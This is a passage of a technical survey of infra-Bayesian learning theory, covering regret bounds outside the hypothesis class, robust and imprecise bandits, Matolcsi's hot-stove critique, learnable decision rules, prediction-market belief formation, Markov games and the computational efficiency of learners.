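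### What a regret bound allows outside its class

Leaving the true environment out of the hypothesis class is sometimes harmless. Gelb describes a learner that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If heads and tails alternate, this probability approaches 1/2, the best approximation in the class. But if the flips come in blocks of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the learner never arrives at a good approximation. At the end of each block, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, and then the other side comes up for twice as long.

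When the learner also acts, it can fail completely. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which one action is always worse than the other, whatever the learner observes. The learner starts with the worse action and keeps playing it as long as its observations strictly alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action the first time they don't. In a bandit, the observations that follow a given action are independent draws from one distribution, so the pattern soon breaks. Even in the least favourable bandit, the learner plays the worse action for little more than two rounds on average. It therefore has very low regret in every bandit, but in an environment where the observations always alternate, it plays the worse action forever.

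Adding environments with memory to the class removes this failure, because a process with two states can produce the alternating sequence. Matolcsi then considers a sequence with a 1 at every position whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by any square above 1. No process with finitely many states makes this sequence likely to continue for long. A learner can therefore have low regret in all such processes and still fail whenever it meets the sequence. He concedes that this exact weakness seems contrived, but a low regret bound doesn't exclude it.

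Even Bayes-optimal agents can fail. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent observes a Morse code message with the promise of a large reward if it keeps taking an action that reduces its reward until a certain round. The large reward never comes, and the agent receives a new message with an apology and another promise. If the agent's prior gives enough weight to the messages being honest and almost none to other explanations of the Morse code, it keeps complying for a substantial fraction of its effective lifespan. The hypothesis class is still learnable, because none of its hypotheses contains a trap.

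That prior is also contrived, and a preference for simple hypotheses may help. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor with a simplicity prior like AIXI's. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, the predictor eventually learns this, even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern. He describes it as an open question whether the predictor also learns the pattern when the even bits are random and only usually 1. The 2011 result is about prediction, and he was unsure whether an agent seeking large future rewards would be as hard to fool.

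### Competing with the best policy in a class

The usual response to nonrealizability is the agnostic standard described earlier for classification. For an agent, this means competing with the best policy in a given class, though that policy may do badly. In classification, the learner can at least check every hypothesis against each new label, but Kosoy and Pathak note that even there, many agnostic problems are computationally intractable although their realizable versions are easy.

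An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If nothing links the reward of one policy to that of another, it has to try them all, and its regret over T rounds grows like √(KT) for K policies. Ignoring constants, this is less than T only after K rounds, so the bound is uninformative until then. If a policy consists of 20 yes-no choices, there are about a million policies, and so about a million such rounds. With 40 choices, there are about a trillion. For infinite classes of policies, Kosoy and Pathak cite results showing that no such guarantee is possible in general.

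In reinforcement learning, one action can also change everything that follows. In the two-button example, this means no agent can reliably match the choice that turns out best in hindsight. Dividing time into episodes gives the agent another chance, but the environment may change between episodes. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments for which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the horizon.

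Theorists have tried other ways to relax realizability. One is to add a term to the regret bound proportional to both T and the distance between the true environment and the class. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a model that is accurate in every state, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. Another is to train an agent in a simulation and prepare it for a real environment whose transition probabilities lie within some distance of the simulated ones, which requires a good simulation. Appel and Kosoy also allow a set of probabilities, but their agent has to learn which sets apply directly from the real environment.

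### Partial hypotheses and the worst case

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presented infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a way around nonrealizability. The basic idea is to replace the single probability distribution in a hypothesis with a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a household robot could use ordinary probabilities for its own movements and the objects it handles, but a set of distributions for people's behaviour. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy traces the basic idea of infra-Bayesianism to imprecise probability theory, which had been mostly the work of decision theorists and economists.

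In a robust bandit, a hypothesis h gives each action x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. In every round, an adversary picks one distribution from the set for the action that the learner has just chosen. It can pick a different one each time and react to anything the learner has done before. An action's value is its expected reward in the worst case, and the hypothesis's value is that of its best action:

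v_h(x) = min E_P[r] over all distributions P in h(x),

V_h = max v_h(x) over all actions x.

The infra-Bayesian regret over T rounds is then

R_h(T) = T × V_h − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

A hypothesis is true if the environment always stays within its credal sets. Several hypotheses can be true at once, because a vague description and a more precise one can both fit. To have low regret on a hypothesis, the learner must have low regret in every environment that fits it, including adversarial ones. If each credal set contains only one distribution, this is ordinary bandit regret.

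Averaging over a credal set instead of taking the minimum would require a weight for each distribution. The weighted average would itself be a single distribution, so the hypothesis would again be a complete description of the environment, which the theory is meant to avoid.

In the betting game, an infra-Bayesian agent can leave open how Omega chooses its questions. For any way of betting, some distribution in the credal set gives a negative expected payoff. Declining always gives zero, so the agent declines.

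Every class of robust bandits is learnable. Matolcsi's proof for finite classes uses the same learner as the proof for ordinary bandits. This learner mostly plays the action with the best average so far. If h is true, the action with the best worst case will average at least V_h in the long run. The learner prefers another action only while that action's average is at least as high, so the adversary can't push the learner's long-run average below V_h. Kosoy extended the result to robust environments with finitely many states, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does.

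### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B for 1,000 rounds. Under its only hypothesis, A gives an average reward between 0.3 and 0.9 in each round, and B gives 0.5. The worst case for A is 0.3, so B is the better choice and guarantees a total reward of 500.

Suppose A in fact always gives a reward of 0.9. An agent that plays B in every round gets a total reward of 500 and has zero infra-Bayesian regret. But its ordinary regret is 400, because an agent that knew the true environment would have played A and received 900.

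Under a second hypothesis, A gives a reward of exactly 0.9 and B gives 0.5. If A does give 0.9, both hypotheses are true, and the second guarantees a total of 900, so an agent that always plays B has a regret of 400 on it. To have low regret on both hypotheses, the agent has to get close to 900 if A gives 0.9, and about 500 or more if A gives less.

A simple rule achieves both. The agent plays A until its total reward falls 40 below what 0.9 per round would have given, then plays B from then on. If A really yields 0.9, chance produces a shortfall that large in fewer than one in a thousand runs, so the expected regret is below 1. If A yields only 0.3, the agent switches after about 67 rounds, having lost about 0.2 in each, or 13 in total. The adversary can't increase this loss by giving high rewards at first, because the agent keeps them.

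Appel and Kosoy state the general principle that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class earns at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how rich the class is. With these two hypotheses alone, if A pays 0.75, the agent is guaranteed only 500, because the second hypothesis is false. Adding hypotheses under which A pays at least 0.4, 0.5 and so on up to 0.8 raises the guarantee to 700. If A instead pays 0.9 in odd rounds and 0.5 in even ones, it averages 0.7, but the highest lower bound that holds in every round is 0.5. The guarantee is then 500 until the class includes a hypothesis that distinguishes odd rounds from even ones.

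A richer class also removes some of the failures that ordinary regret bounds allow. Take the square-free sequence, and suppose that the agent loses 3 each time it observes a 1 and 1 each time it uses the worse action. Matolcsi adds the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and an adversary can choose the others. The adversary can then make two thirds of the bits 1, so an agent that avoids the worse action loses an average of 2 per round. If the adversary produces the square-free sequence instead, about 61% of the bits are 1, and the agent loses about 1.82 per round from them. An agent that plays the worse action whenever it sees this sequence loses another 1 per round, for a total of 2.82. This is well above 2, so the agent has high regret on the added hypothesis. A learner with low regret on that hypothesis can't have this weakness, even though no hypothesis in its class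 describes the full sequence.

Without such a hypothesis, the agent can remain vulnerable to the alternating sequence. If the class contains only robust bandits, an adversary that can reliably produce the alternating sequence can also produce a 1 in every round. The agent then loses 3 per round, compared with only 2.5 when the adversary alternates and fools it. The vulnerability therefore never raises the agent's worst-case loss.

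### The hot stove

Matolcsi's main criticism is that the guarantee can stop ruling out harmful actions when an agent has good luck it can't explain. For example, an agent may have learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. If the rain then stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its hypotheses explains why so many good things are happening, the guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

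The arithmetic is the same as in the two-option example. Suppose the agent earns 0.2 per round by keeping its hand off the stove, and other sources of reward add between 0 and 0.8. If the agent knows nothing about those other sources, its hypothesis guarantees only 0.2. If they actually add 0.5, an agent that burns its hand every round still gets 0.5, which is more than the guarantee, so its regret is negative.

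A hypothesis under which everything else adds at least 0.5 per round would solve this, because it guarantees 0.7 and the burnt agent gets only 0.5. But luck is rarely so regular, and Matolcsi doubts that a hypothesis about average luck can be made precise. Hypotheses that specify a minimum over every 100 rounds, or every 1,000, are all false in an environment where the runs of good and bad luck keep getting longer. A minimum over the agent's whole life would depend on the discount factor γ, but learnability requires hypotheses that stay fixed as γ approaches 1. Without this requirement, if an agent's effective lifespan were 10,000 rounds, the class could include a stove that burns it 5,000 times and then turns things to gold, which would take half the agent's life to test.

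One reply to Matolcsi was that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, as any learner must and as early chemists did. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring, since it had already burnt its hand many times, and that the weather shouldn't affect what it had learned about stoves.

Another reply was that a natural learning algorithm wouldn't touch the stove, even though the regret bound doesn't forbid it. An algorithm based on optimism, for example, would touch the stove only if doing so were worthwhile under some hypothesis that is still plausible, assuming the policy it follows is sensible. This is a reasonable defence of particular algorithms, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the regret bound alone describes what we want from an agent.

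One stronger requirement then proposed to fill the gap was that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal for the true hypothesis when a little noise is added. This was withdrawn in a follow-up because two hypotheses can both be true and have different optimal policies. In the example above, always playing A is optimal under one hypothesis and always playing B is optimal under the other. The follow-up also suggested that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to stop testing the stove, because touching it could always help in some indirect way.

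In a companion post, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi called the guarantees "pretty weak" in general environments but better than those of classical learning theory, which work well only if the class contains the full environment. He doubted that theory could identify a hypothesis class detailed enough to give good guarantees and still small enough to fit in a realistic agent. The first person to reply thought it natural to assume that a rich and tractable prior exists, and pointed to deep learning, where simple algorithms work across very different domains. That is evidence that something makes broad learning feasible, but not that it takes the form of a prior over partial hypotheses.

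### Other decision rules

The stove problem comes from evaluating each hypothesis by its worst case, so a less pessimistic decision rule might avoid it. Kosoy has examined such alternatives, using learnability as the test. A decision rule scores each credal set, and the agent tries to maximize that score. The rule passes if a single learner can approach the best achievable score under every hypothesis in some natural class.

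Many plausible rules are not learnable in general, such as one that adds the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another. Suppose a farmer grows wheat and rice, and scores each hypothesis by adding the worst average wheat harvest to the worst average rice harvest. In a normal year each crop yields 0.5, and the farmer can raise one of them by 0.1 with extra work. In a drought, wheat yields 1 and rice yields nothing. In a flood, rice yields 1 and wheat yields nothing.

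Under one hypothesis, every year is either normal or a drought. The worst case for rice is constant drought, where the farmer can't improve the result. The worst case for wheat is that every year is normal, so the farmer should use normal years to help the wheat. Under another hypothesis, every year is either normal or a flood, and the farmer should help the rice. If every year turns out normal, both hypotheses remain true and no amount of experience will rule out either one. However the farmer divides the extra work, the score under at least one hypothesis is at least 0.05 below the best possible.

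Kosoy found two kinds of rule that pass. The first takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases for the same reward, with the ordinary worst-case rule at one extreme. Under the second, a larger credal set never has a lower score, so an agent can in effect assume that the environment will cooperate. Kosoy doesn't consider this second kind very interesting. Whether any other kinds exist is an open problem. If none do, she argues, this would be a new justification for the worst-case rule, since as far as she knows no one has used learnability to derive a decision theory. The justification would be weaker than it sounds, though, because the weighted averages also pass.

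Kosoy has also put learning ahead of the theory of how agents should update their beliefs. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it, but an agent that does so may abandon its own plans. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, the agent wins. Otherwise the agent learns only that it isn't yellow and has to bet on red or black. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with probability exactly 2/3, while the probability for a plan to bet on red could be as low as 1/3. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the worst-case probability of winning is 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so it switches to red.

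In 1993, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an update rule without this defect, and the infra-Bayesian rule is equivalent to it. Kosoy therefore sees the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning as the theory's main novelty. When someone suggested that good guarantees had required the new update rule, she wasn't sure. She thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice, and she had only begun to work on those.

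## The regret bounds proved for robust bandits and online decisions

A proof that a class of robust bandits is learnable does not show whether a learner needs a hundred rounds or a trillion to learn it. The earliest rate discussed here comes from research on games, where the adversary is a real opponent.

### Games against an unseen opponent

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that plays T episodes of H steps each against an opponent. At every step, both players see the current state and act at the same time. Their actions together determine the learner's reward and the probabilities of the next state, but the learner never sees the opponent's actions. In infra-Bayesian terms, each possible set of rules for the game is a hypothesis, and the opponent is the adversary that picks distributions from the hypothesis's credal sets.

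The previous section's exponential lower bound on regret against the best choice in hindsight comes from this paper. The proof uses a combination lock much like the earlier password, with two choices at each step. The correct combination stays the same, but the opponent relabels the states at random in every episode, so the learner can't learn anything about its choices from the states it passes through. It can learn whether all its choices were right only from the reward at the end. With 20 steps, the regret stays proportional to T for roughly the first million episodes.

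The learner's benchmark is therefore the minimax value, the highest expected reward it could guarantee against every opponent. In the lock game this value is close to zero, because an opponent could change the combination in every episode.

The learner can't work out the rules however long it plays, because it never sees the opponent's actions, which help determine what happens. The algorithm of Tian and colleagues doesn't need to know the rules. For every state and step, it keeps an optimistic estimate of future reward and a set of weights on its own actions, and it updates both from the rewards it receives. Its regret is at most of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall reaches 0.01 after a million episodes, whereas with regret of order √T it would take 10,000 episodes. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has, which is a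 great advantage against several opponents, since five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

### Robust bandits with linear equations

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), dropped the states but allowed infinitely many actions. "Imprecise bandit" is her earlier name for a robust bandit. If there are only a few actions, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits are good enough. With infinitely many, the learner needs some structure that connects the outcomes of different actions.

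In her setting this structure is linear. A hypothesis is a vector of d numbers. Together with the chosen action, it determines w linear equations, and the credal set contains every distribution whose expected outcome satisfies them. In one of her examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. The adversary decides how the trips divide between beach and cinema, since this may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. If the wait is longer on the beach road, the worst case is that everyone goes to the beach, so a cautious city makes the two waits equal.

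An ordinary bandit algorithm could fail here because the division keeps changing. Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits don't fit either, because they need a limited number of actions or a reward that varies smoothly with the action, while drivers may suddenly switch roads when a red light becomes slightly too long. Kosoy proves that in her setting a learner can keep its infra-Bayesian regret to the order of

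(R/S) × d² × w^(5/6) × √T,

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. R and S are two further properties of the hypothesis class. The number of actions doesn't appear, because the learner only ever uses actions that are optimal under some hypothesis.

The algorithm applies optimism in the face of uncertainty to guaranteed reward. It keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data, picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and repeats that hypothesis's best action while comparing the average outcome with that hypothesis's equations. If they agree, the learner is earning about as much as the chosen hypothesis guarantees, which is almost certainly at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. If they disagree, the learner may be losing reward, but it can soon discard enough hypotheses to reduce the set's volume by a constant factor. After about d² such cuts,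 again up to logarithmic factors, the remaining hypotheses are so close together that choosing the wrong one loses little reward.

The thesis also contains a faster rate, with regret growing only with log T. This rate holds if, under every hypothesis, each inferior action yields at least g less than the best action guarantees, even when the adversary is as generous as its credal set allows. The condition is demanding because it compares the best case of each inferior action with the worst case of the best action.

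Kosoy listed two limits of the main bound: it held only in expectation, and the learner had to know the horizon in advance. The journal version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) removes the first limit with a bound that holds with any desired probability 1 − δ but is larger by a factor of about √ln(1/δ). For a failure probability of one in a million, this factor is 3.7. The learner still needs the horizon to set one of its parameters. A standard remedy is to guess a horizon and restart with twice the guess whenever time runs out, which multiplies a √T bound by about 3.4.

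The size of the other factors is a more serious problem. In a medical example from the same paper, a doctor adjusts a patient's drugs every month. The patient has three symptoms, one of which is unpredictable, and five unknown numbers describe how the drugs affect the other two. Kosoy calculates that d is 10, w is 5, S is 1 and R is at most 12. Even without constants and logarithms, the bound is about 4,600 × √T. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, this exceeds the worst possible regret until the doctor has prescribed treatment about 5 million times, which would take over 400,000 years. The algorithm may do far better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

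### What R and S measure

S is the sine of an angle. The possible expected outcomes form a convex body, which is a triangle if there are three outcomes. The equations of a hypothesis cut a flat slice through this body. If the slice meets the surface of the body at a shallow angle, an average outcome can come very close to satisfying the equations and still be far from every possible expected outcome that satisfies them exactly. The learner then sees an almost perfect fit while earning much less than the hypothesis guarantees.

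In many natural cases S is not small. It equals 1 if each hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, or the probability of one event given another. If each hypothesis fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events, S is at least 1/k. But when the possible outcomes form a ball, S approaches zero as the slice becomes tangent to it.

For a hypothesis with a single equation, R compares the largest size of the equation's coefficients, over all actions and hypotheses, with the smallest. When R is large, a slight change in the action can change the credal set abruptly. Kosoy gives a family of examples with two-dimensional hypotheses and an adjustable number λ, in which R is at most λ + 1. For nearly every action, the credal set is almost the same whichever hypothesis is true. Only a narrow range of actions is good, and its width shrinks like 1/λ, so the learner has to search for it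 with almost no information about where it is. If λ is T^(3/2), every learner has regret proportional to T.

It follows that if a general bound has the form g(R) × √T, then g must grow at least as fast as the cube root of R. A similar example shows that the bound must also grow at least roughly as fast as √(1/S) as S shrinks. The proved bound is proportional to R and to 1/S, so there is room to improve it. For ordinary linear bandits, a special case of this setting, the proved bound gives d²√T, whereas the best possible order is d√T. Kosoy also doesn't know whether the factor w^(5/6) is needed.

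### Why equalities are easier than inequalities

A hypothesis that gives only a lower or upper limit would often be more natural, for instance that an action yields at least 0.3 on average. Kosoy restricts her hypotheses to equations because, in her early attempts, simple examples in which each hypothesis was an inequality on the expected reward often had poor regret bounds. The lower bound for small S includes inequalities as a limiting case, and a toy version of it shows why they cause this problem.

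Suppose the learner picks a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the outcome is a point in the unit ball. The reward is the outcome's coordinate along the chosen direction. Each hypothesis has its own direction u and caps the outcome's expected coordinate along u at 1/2. Under that hypothesis, picking −u guarantees an expected reward of at least −1/2, and no other direction guarantees as much.

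The adversary can reply to any choice with the point 0.51 units in the opposite direction, for a reward of −0.51. This reply satisfies the inequality unless the learner's choice is within about 11 degrees of −u. All other choices earn the same reward, so the learner can't use the rewards to work out which choices are closer to −u. In ten dimensions, only about one direction in 17 million is within 11 degrees of −u.

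Over a longer horizon, the adversary can use a smaller margin, which leaves the learner a smaller target. Kosoy's lower bound on regret in n dimensions is of order T^((n−3)/(n−1)), which is about T^0.78 for ten dimensions and T^0.98 for 101. No upper bound on regret with a fixed exponent below 1 can therefore hold in every dimension, even though n numbers are enough to describe each hypothesis.

If the expected coordinate had to be exactly 1/2, the adversary could no longer reply this way to most choices, and every average outcome would give the learner a linear equation for u. In this version S is at least 0.86 in every dimension, so Kosoy's theorem gives regret of order √T.

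If the learner observes only its reward, any equation that restricts the expected reward determines it completely, and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit. To avoid this, the hypotheses have to describe something besides the reward, such as the traffic on each road, or include equations for the square and higher powers of the reward.

### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy replaced the linear structure with a measure that applies to any class of hypotheses. They adapted it from the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses that describe the environment completely.

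Let f_M(a) be the expected reward of action a under hypothesis M, and let B(a) be the distribution of outcomes that the learner currently expects after a. Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily someone could tell two distributions apart from samples. For a small tolerance ε, one version of the coefficient is

dec(ε) = min over p of max over M of { max f_M − E_p[f_M(a)] },

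where p is a probability distribution over actions, max f_M is the reward of the best action under M, and M ranges over the hypotheses that satisfy

E_p[D²(B(a), M(a))] ≤ ε².

The learner picks p to limit its loss under the worst of the hypotheses that p would hardly help it tell apart from its current belief. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always act in a way that either earns a good reward or provides useful information.

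For example, suppose the learner believes that each of two options gives a reward with probability 0.5, and ε is 0.01. By symmetry, its best p gives the two options equal probability. The worst hypothesis within the tolerance then has reward probabilities of about 0.514 and 0.486, so the learner loses about 0.014 per round, or 1.4ε. If ε is 1/√T, the total loss over T rounds is about 1.4√T, which grows at the familiar √T rate.

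Appel and Kosoy make three changes for partial hypotheses. First, the distance becomes one-sided, so it is zero whenever the learner's belief lies inside a hypothesis's credal set, however large the set is, because a vague hypothesis allows everything that a more precise one does. Second, the regret term compares the reward the hypothesis guarantees with the reward the learner expects under its own belief. Third, the sharp cutoff at ε² becomes gradual, so a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts with half its weight.

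The learner's regret is then at most

2T × dec(√(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

Here β limits how far its beliefs stray from the true hypothesis in total, α limits how much they overestimate its reward, and δ is the probability that one of these limits fails. There is also a lower bound, but it is much weaker. Leaving out the cost of forming beliefs, the two compare as follows:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret is at most of order | Regret is at least of order |
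|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | No bound from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For a million rounds, the upper bound in the middle row is about 32,000 and the lower bound is 1,000, again ignoring constants. Foster and colleagues prove bounds with a much smaller gap for complete hypotheses.

The two bounds are still close enough to determine which classes have regret of at most order T^q for some q below 1. A class has such a rate if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the learner can form good enough beliefs. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no learner achieves such a rate. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable only if it has such a rate. This is stricter than requiring the average regret to vanish, since it excludes a class whose best possible regret is T/ln T.

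### Beliefs from a prediction market

The upper bound requires a way to form beliefs. Bayes' rule isn't enough for partial hypotheses, because a hypothesis that allows a set of distributions doesn't assign a single probability to what the learner has just seen. Appel and Kosoy instead use a prediction market, an idea that comes partly from logical induction.

Each hypothesis has its own bettor, who bets against the market's odds whenever they fall outside the hypothesis's credal set. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor makes a steady profit as long as the odds stay wrong. But the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can hold more than this total, so the total error is limited. For a finite class H and failure probability δ, it is at most ln(2|H|/δ) over any number of rounds. With 2²⁰ hypotheses and δ = 1%, this is about 19.

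An accurate market can still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis implies only that an action yields at least 0.7, the action always yields 0.8, and the odds imply 0.9. The odds are compatible with the hypothesis, so its bettor has nothing to bet against, yet the learner overestimates its reward by 0.1 in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimist, a bettor that profits whenever the market expects too much reward. With this addition, the total overestimate grows only like √T. Over 10,000 rounds with the same failure probability, the total is at most about 470.

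For an infinite class, the algorithm covers the hypotheses with finitely many slightly enlarged credal sets and assigns a bettor to each. In the linear setting of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, this gives a regret bound that grows with d instead of d². In the medical example, d is 10, so the number of treatments needed before the bound becomes informative falls about a hundredfold, but reaching that number would still take thousands of years at one prescription a month.

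Appel and Kosoy also return to the games of Tian and colleagues. They treat the learner's policy for a whole episode as a single action and everything that happens in the episode as its outcome. With n states and A actions, their regret bound is of order H√(n³AT), which reduces the exponent of T from 2/3 to 1/2 but grows faster with the number of states. If both bounds use the same reward scale and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only after about n⁷A episodes, or 20 million for ten states and two actions.

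Their proof does use inequalities. It replaces each hypothesis with a simpler one that recommends a single action in each state and step. The simpler hypothesis gives a lower bound on a combination of that action's reward and what follows. The bound for games grows with the number of actions, so the proof doesn't conflict with the toy example, where the learner can choose among infinitely many directions.

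### Predictions that allow more than one answer

Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) counts mistakes in prediction and leaves out actions and rewards. Each hypothesis assigns a set of permitted labels to each instance. In each round, the learner sees an instance and predicts a set of labels, and then one label appears. The prediction is correct if it contains that label and only labels that the true hypothesis permits.

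Every class of hypotheses falls into one of three groups, according to how many mistakes the best learner makes over N rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes stays below a constant, grows like √N or grows in proportion to N. The same three groups apply to learners that randomize their predictions.

The middle group exists because the learner can't detect some mistakes. Suppose every instance permits both 0 and 1, except one unknown instance that permits only 0. If the learner predicts "0 or 1" there, it makes a mistake but can't tell, because it sees only a 0, which its prediction allowed. A learner told the permitted labels after each round would make this mistake only once.

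Without that information, the learner could switch to predicting just 0 for an instance once it has seen k zeros there and no ones. It then makes up to k mistakes on the exceptional instance. On an ordinary instance it makes at most one, when a 1 appears, but an adversary can cause this about N/k times by moving from one instance to the next. The total is smallest when k is about √N. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would wait for 100 zeros and make at most about 200 mistakes. No rule does fundamentally better, because an adversary can exploit a learner that waits either longer or less.

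To prove the general theorem, *Ambiguous Online Learning* represents the adversary's possible strategies as trees and shows that the best learner's number of mistakes can be calculated from them. If an adversary with unlimited time can force N² mistakes, it can force N of them within the first N² rounds. So if a class has no constant limit on mistakes, the adversary can force at least about √N mistakes in N rounds. This rules out a best rate of log N, for example.

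### A stronger benchmark for games

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, prove regret of order √T in the setting of Tian and colleagues, for a benchmark that is harder to match than the minimax value. The benchmark is what the learner could have guaranteed if the opponent had been limited to the strategies it actually used. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays only rock and paper, and a win scores 1 point and a loss −1. A player can guarantee an average of only 0 points per round against an arbitrary opponent, but can guarantee an average of 1/3 against one limited to rock and paper by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third.

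Here the benchmark adjusts to the opponent automatically, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner would need an additional hypothesis describing the opponent's habits to get a similar benefit. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark becomes the one used in ordinary regret.

Liu and colleagues also explain why earlier algorithms did no better than T^(2/3) regret. Those algorithms estimate the future loss from each state by averaging past experience, and the average lags when the opponent changes. Suppose a state causes no loss for 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000. The running average never exceeds 0.01, so over those 10,000 episodes the learner chooses its actions in the preceding step as if the state caused a total loss of at most 100, when the true total is 10,000.

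Forgetting old data sooner reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. If the learner restarts every W episodes out of a total of T, it loses about W by reacting late and about T/√W by relearning the same things. For a million episodes, the best W is about 10,000, or T^(2/3), and each loss is then also about 10,000.

The new algorithm avoids this compromise by considering complete tables of future losses, one entry per state, and judging each table by the total loss over whole episodes. Liu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is the first worst-case guarantee of order √T in this setting. Appel and Kosoy had already published the same rate for regret against the minimax value, under a limit on the total reward in an episode, so the clearest advance is the stronger benchmark. For a game with ten states, five steps and 2,000 episodes, the upper limit on the number of tables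 is about 10⁴⁰, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

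## Whether the learners can be run on a computer

Regret measures lost reward but not the computation needed to avoid losing it. In Appel and Kosoy's prediction market, for example, the bound on total error grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, while the computation grows with the number itself. With 2⁴⁰ hypotheses and a failure probability of 1%, the total error is at most about 33 over any number of rounds, but the learner has to keep track of about a trillion bettors.

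### What counts as efficient

Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and keeps its regret below T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α above zero. The time limit alone is easy to meet, because a learner's input includes everything it has observed so far.

Suppose n numbers describe a problem, and a learner needs 2ⁿ steps to find a good action. It could play an arbitrary action for the first 2ⁿ rounds and do the calculation afterwards. By then it has played at least 2ⁿ rounds, so its running time is polynomial in the length of the history. Its regret is also sublinear, because for any fixed n the share of rounds wasted approaches zero as play continues, but for n = 40 the learner wastes about a trillion rounds.

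The limit on regret excludes this learner because its regret after T = 2ⁿ rounds is about T. With α = 1/2, the polynomial would have to reach √T = 2^(n/2), which grows faster than any polynomial in n. It is about a thousand for n = 20, a million for n = 40 and a trillion for n = 80.

### The warm-up algorithm

The efficient learner of Kosoy and Pathak handles a special case of the linear setting in Kosoy's thesis. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of equations

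Cy + Bx + d = 0,

where x is the action and y is the expected outcome. The adversary can pick any distribution whose expected outcome satisfies them.

For example, let the action be a number x between −1 and 1 and the outcome be a point (u, s) in a disc of radius 1. The true hypothesis is that u = x/2 on average, and the adversary controls s. The learner combines each action with its average outcome in a vector (1, x, u, s). All the vectors that the hypothesis permits lie in the same three-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space.

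Suppose for now that there is no noise and that the adversary keeps s at −0.2. After trying x = 0 and x = 1, the learner can predict the outcome of every other action. It hasn't yet learned that s can change, but its predictions stay correct as long as s doesn't. If the adversary switches to −0.8, the new observation reveals the third and last dimension of the subspace. The learner can therefore fail to predict an outcome only three times, although infinitely many hypotheses fit the setting.

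With noise, an average never lies exactly in the true subspace, so the learner can't add a whole dimension with certainty. It keeps an ellipsoid instead, which starts as a small ball and grows in the directions it has observed. The warm-up algorithm divides the rounds into blocks of n rounds and repeats four steps:

1. For each action, find the outcomes whose combined vectors lie inside the ellipsoid. These are the outcomes that the learner currently considers possible.
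2. If some action has no possible outcomes, choose that action. Otherwise, choose the action with the best worst case over its possible outcomes.
3. Play the chosen action n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the combined vector of the action and this average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

The second step is optimistic because the learner starts by treating too few outcomes as possible, which makes each action's worst case look better than it is. If the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the learner has received about as much reward as it expected, and therefore nearly as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. The shortfall per round is about 1/√n, the size of the noise in an average of n outcomes. The total loss over all such blocks is about T/√n.

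A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can add regret on the order of n. Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, and its final size is limited, so the number of these blocks grows only like log n. The total regret is then about n log n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). A million rounds would be split into 100 blocks of 10,000, with regret of order 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

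### From T^(2/3) to the square root of T

The warm-up algorithm is wasteful because it finishes every block, even if the first few outcomes show that its expectations were badly wrong. The main algorithm checks the average after each outcome and ends the block once it has enough evidence.

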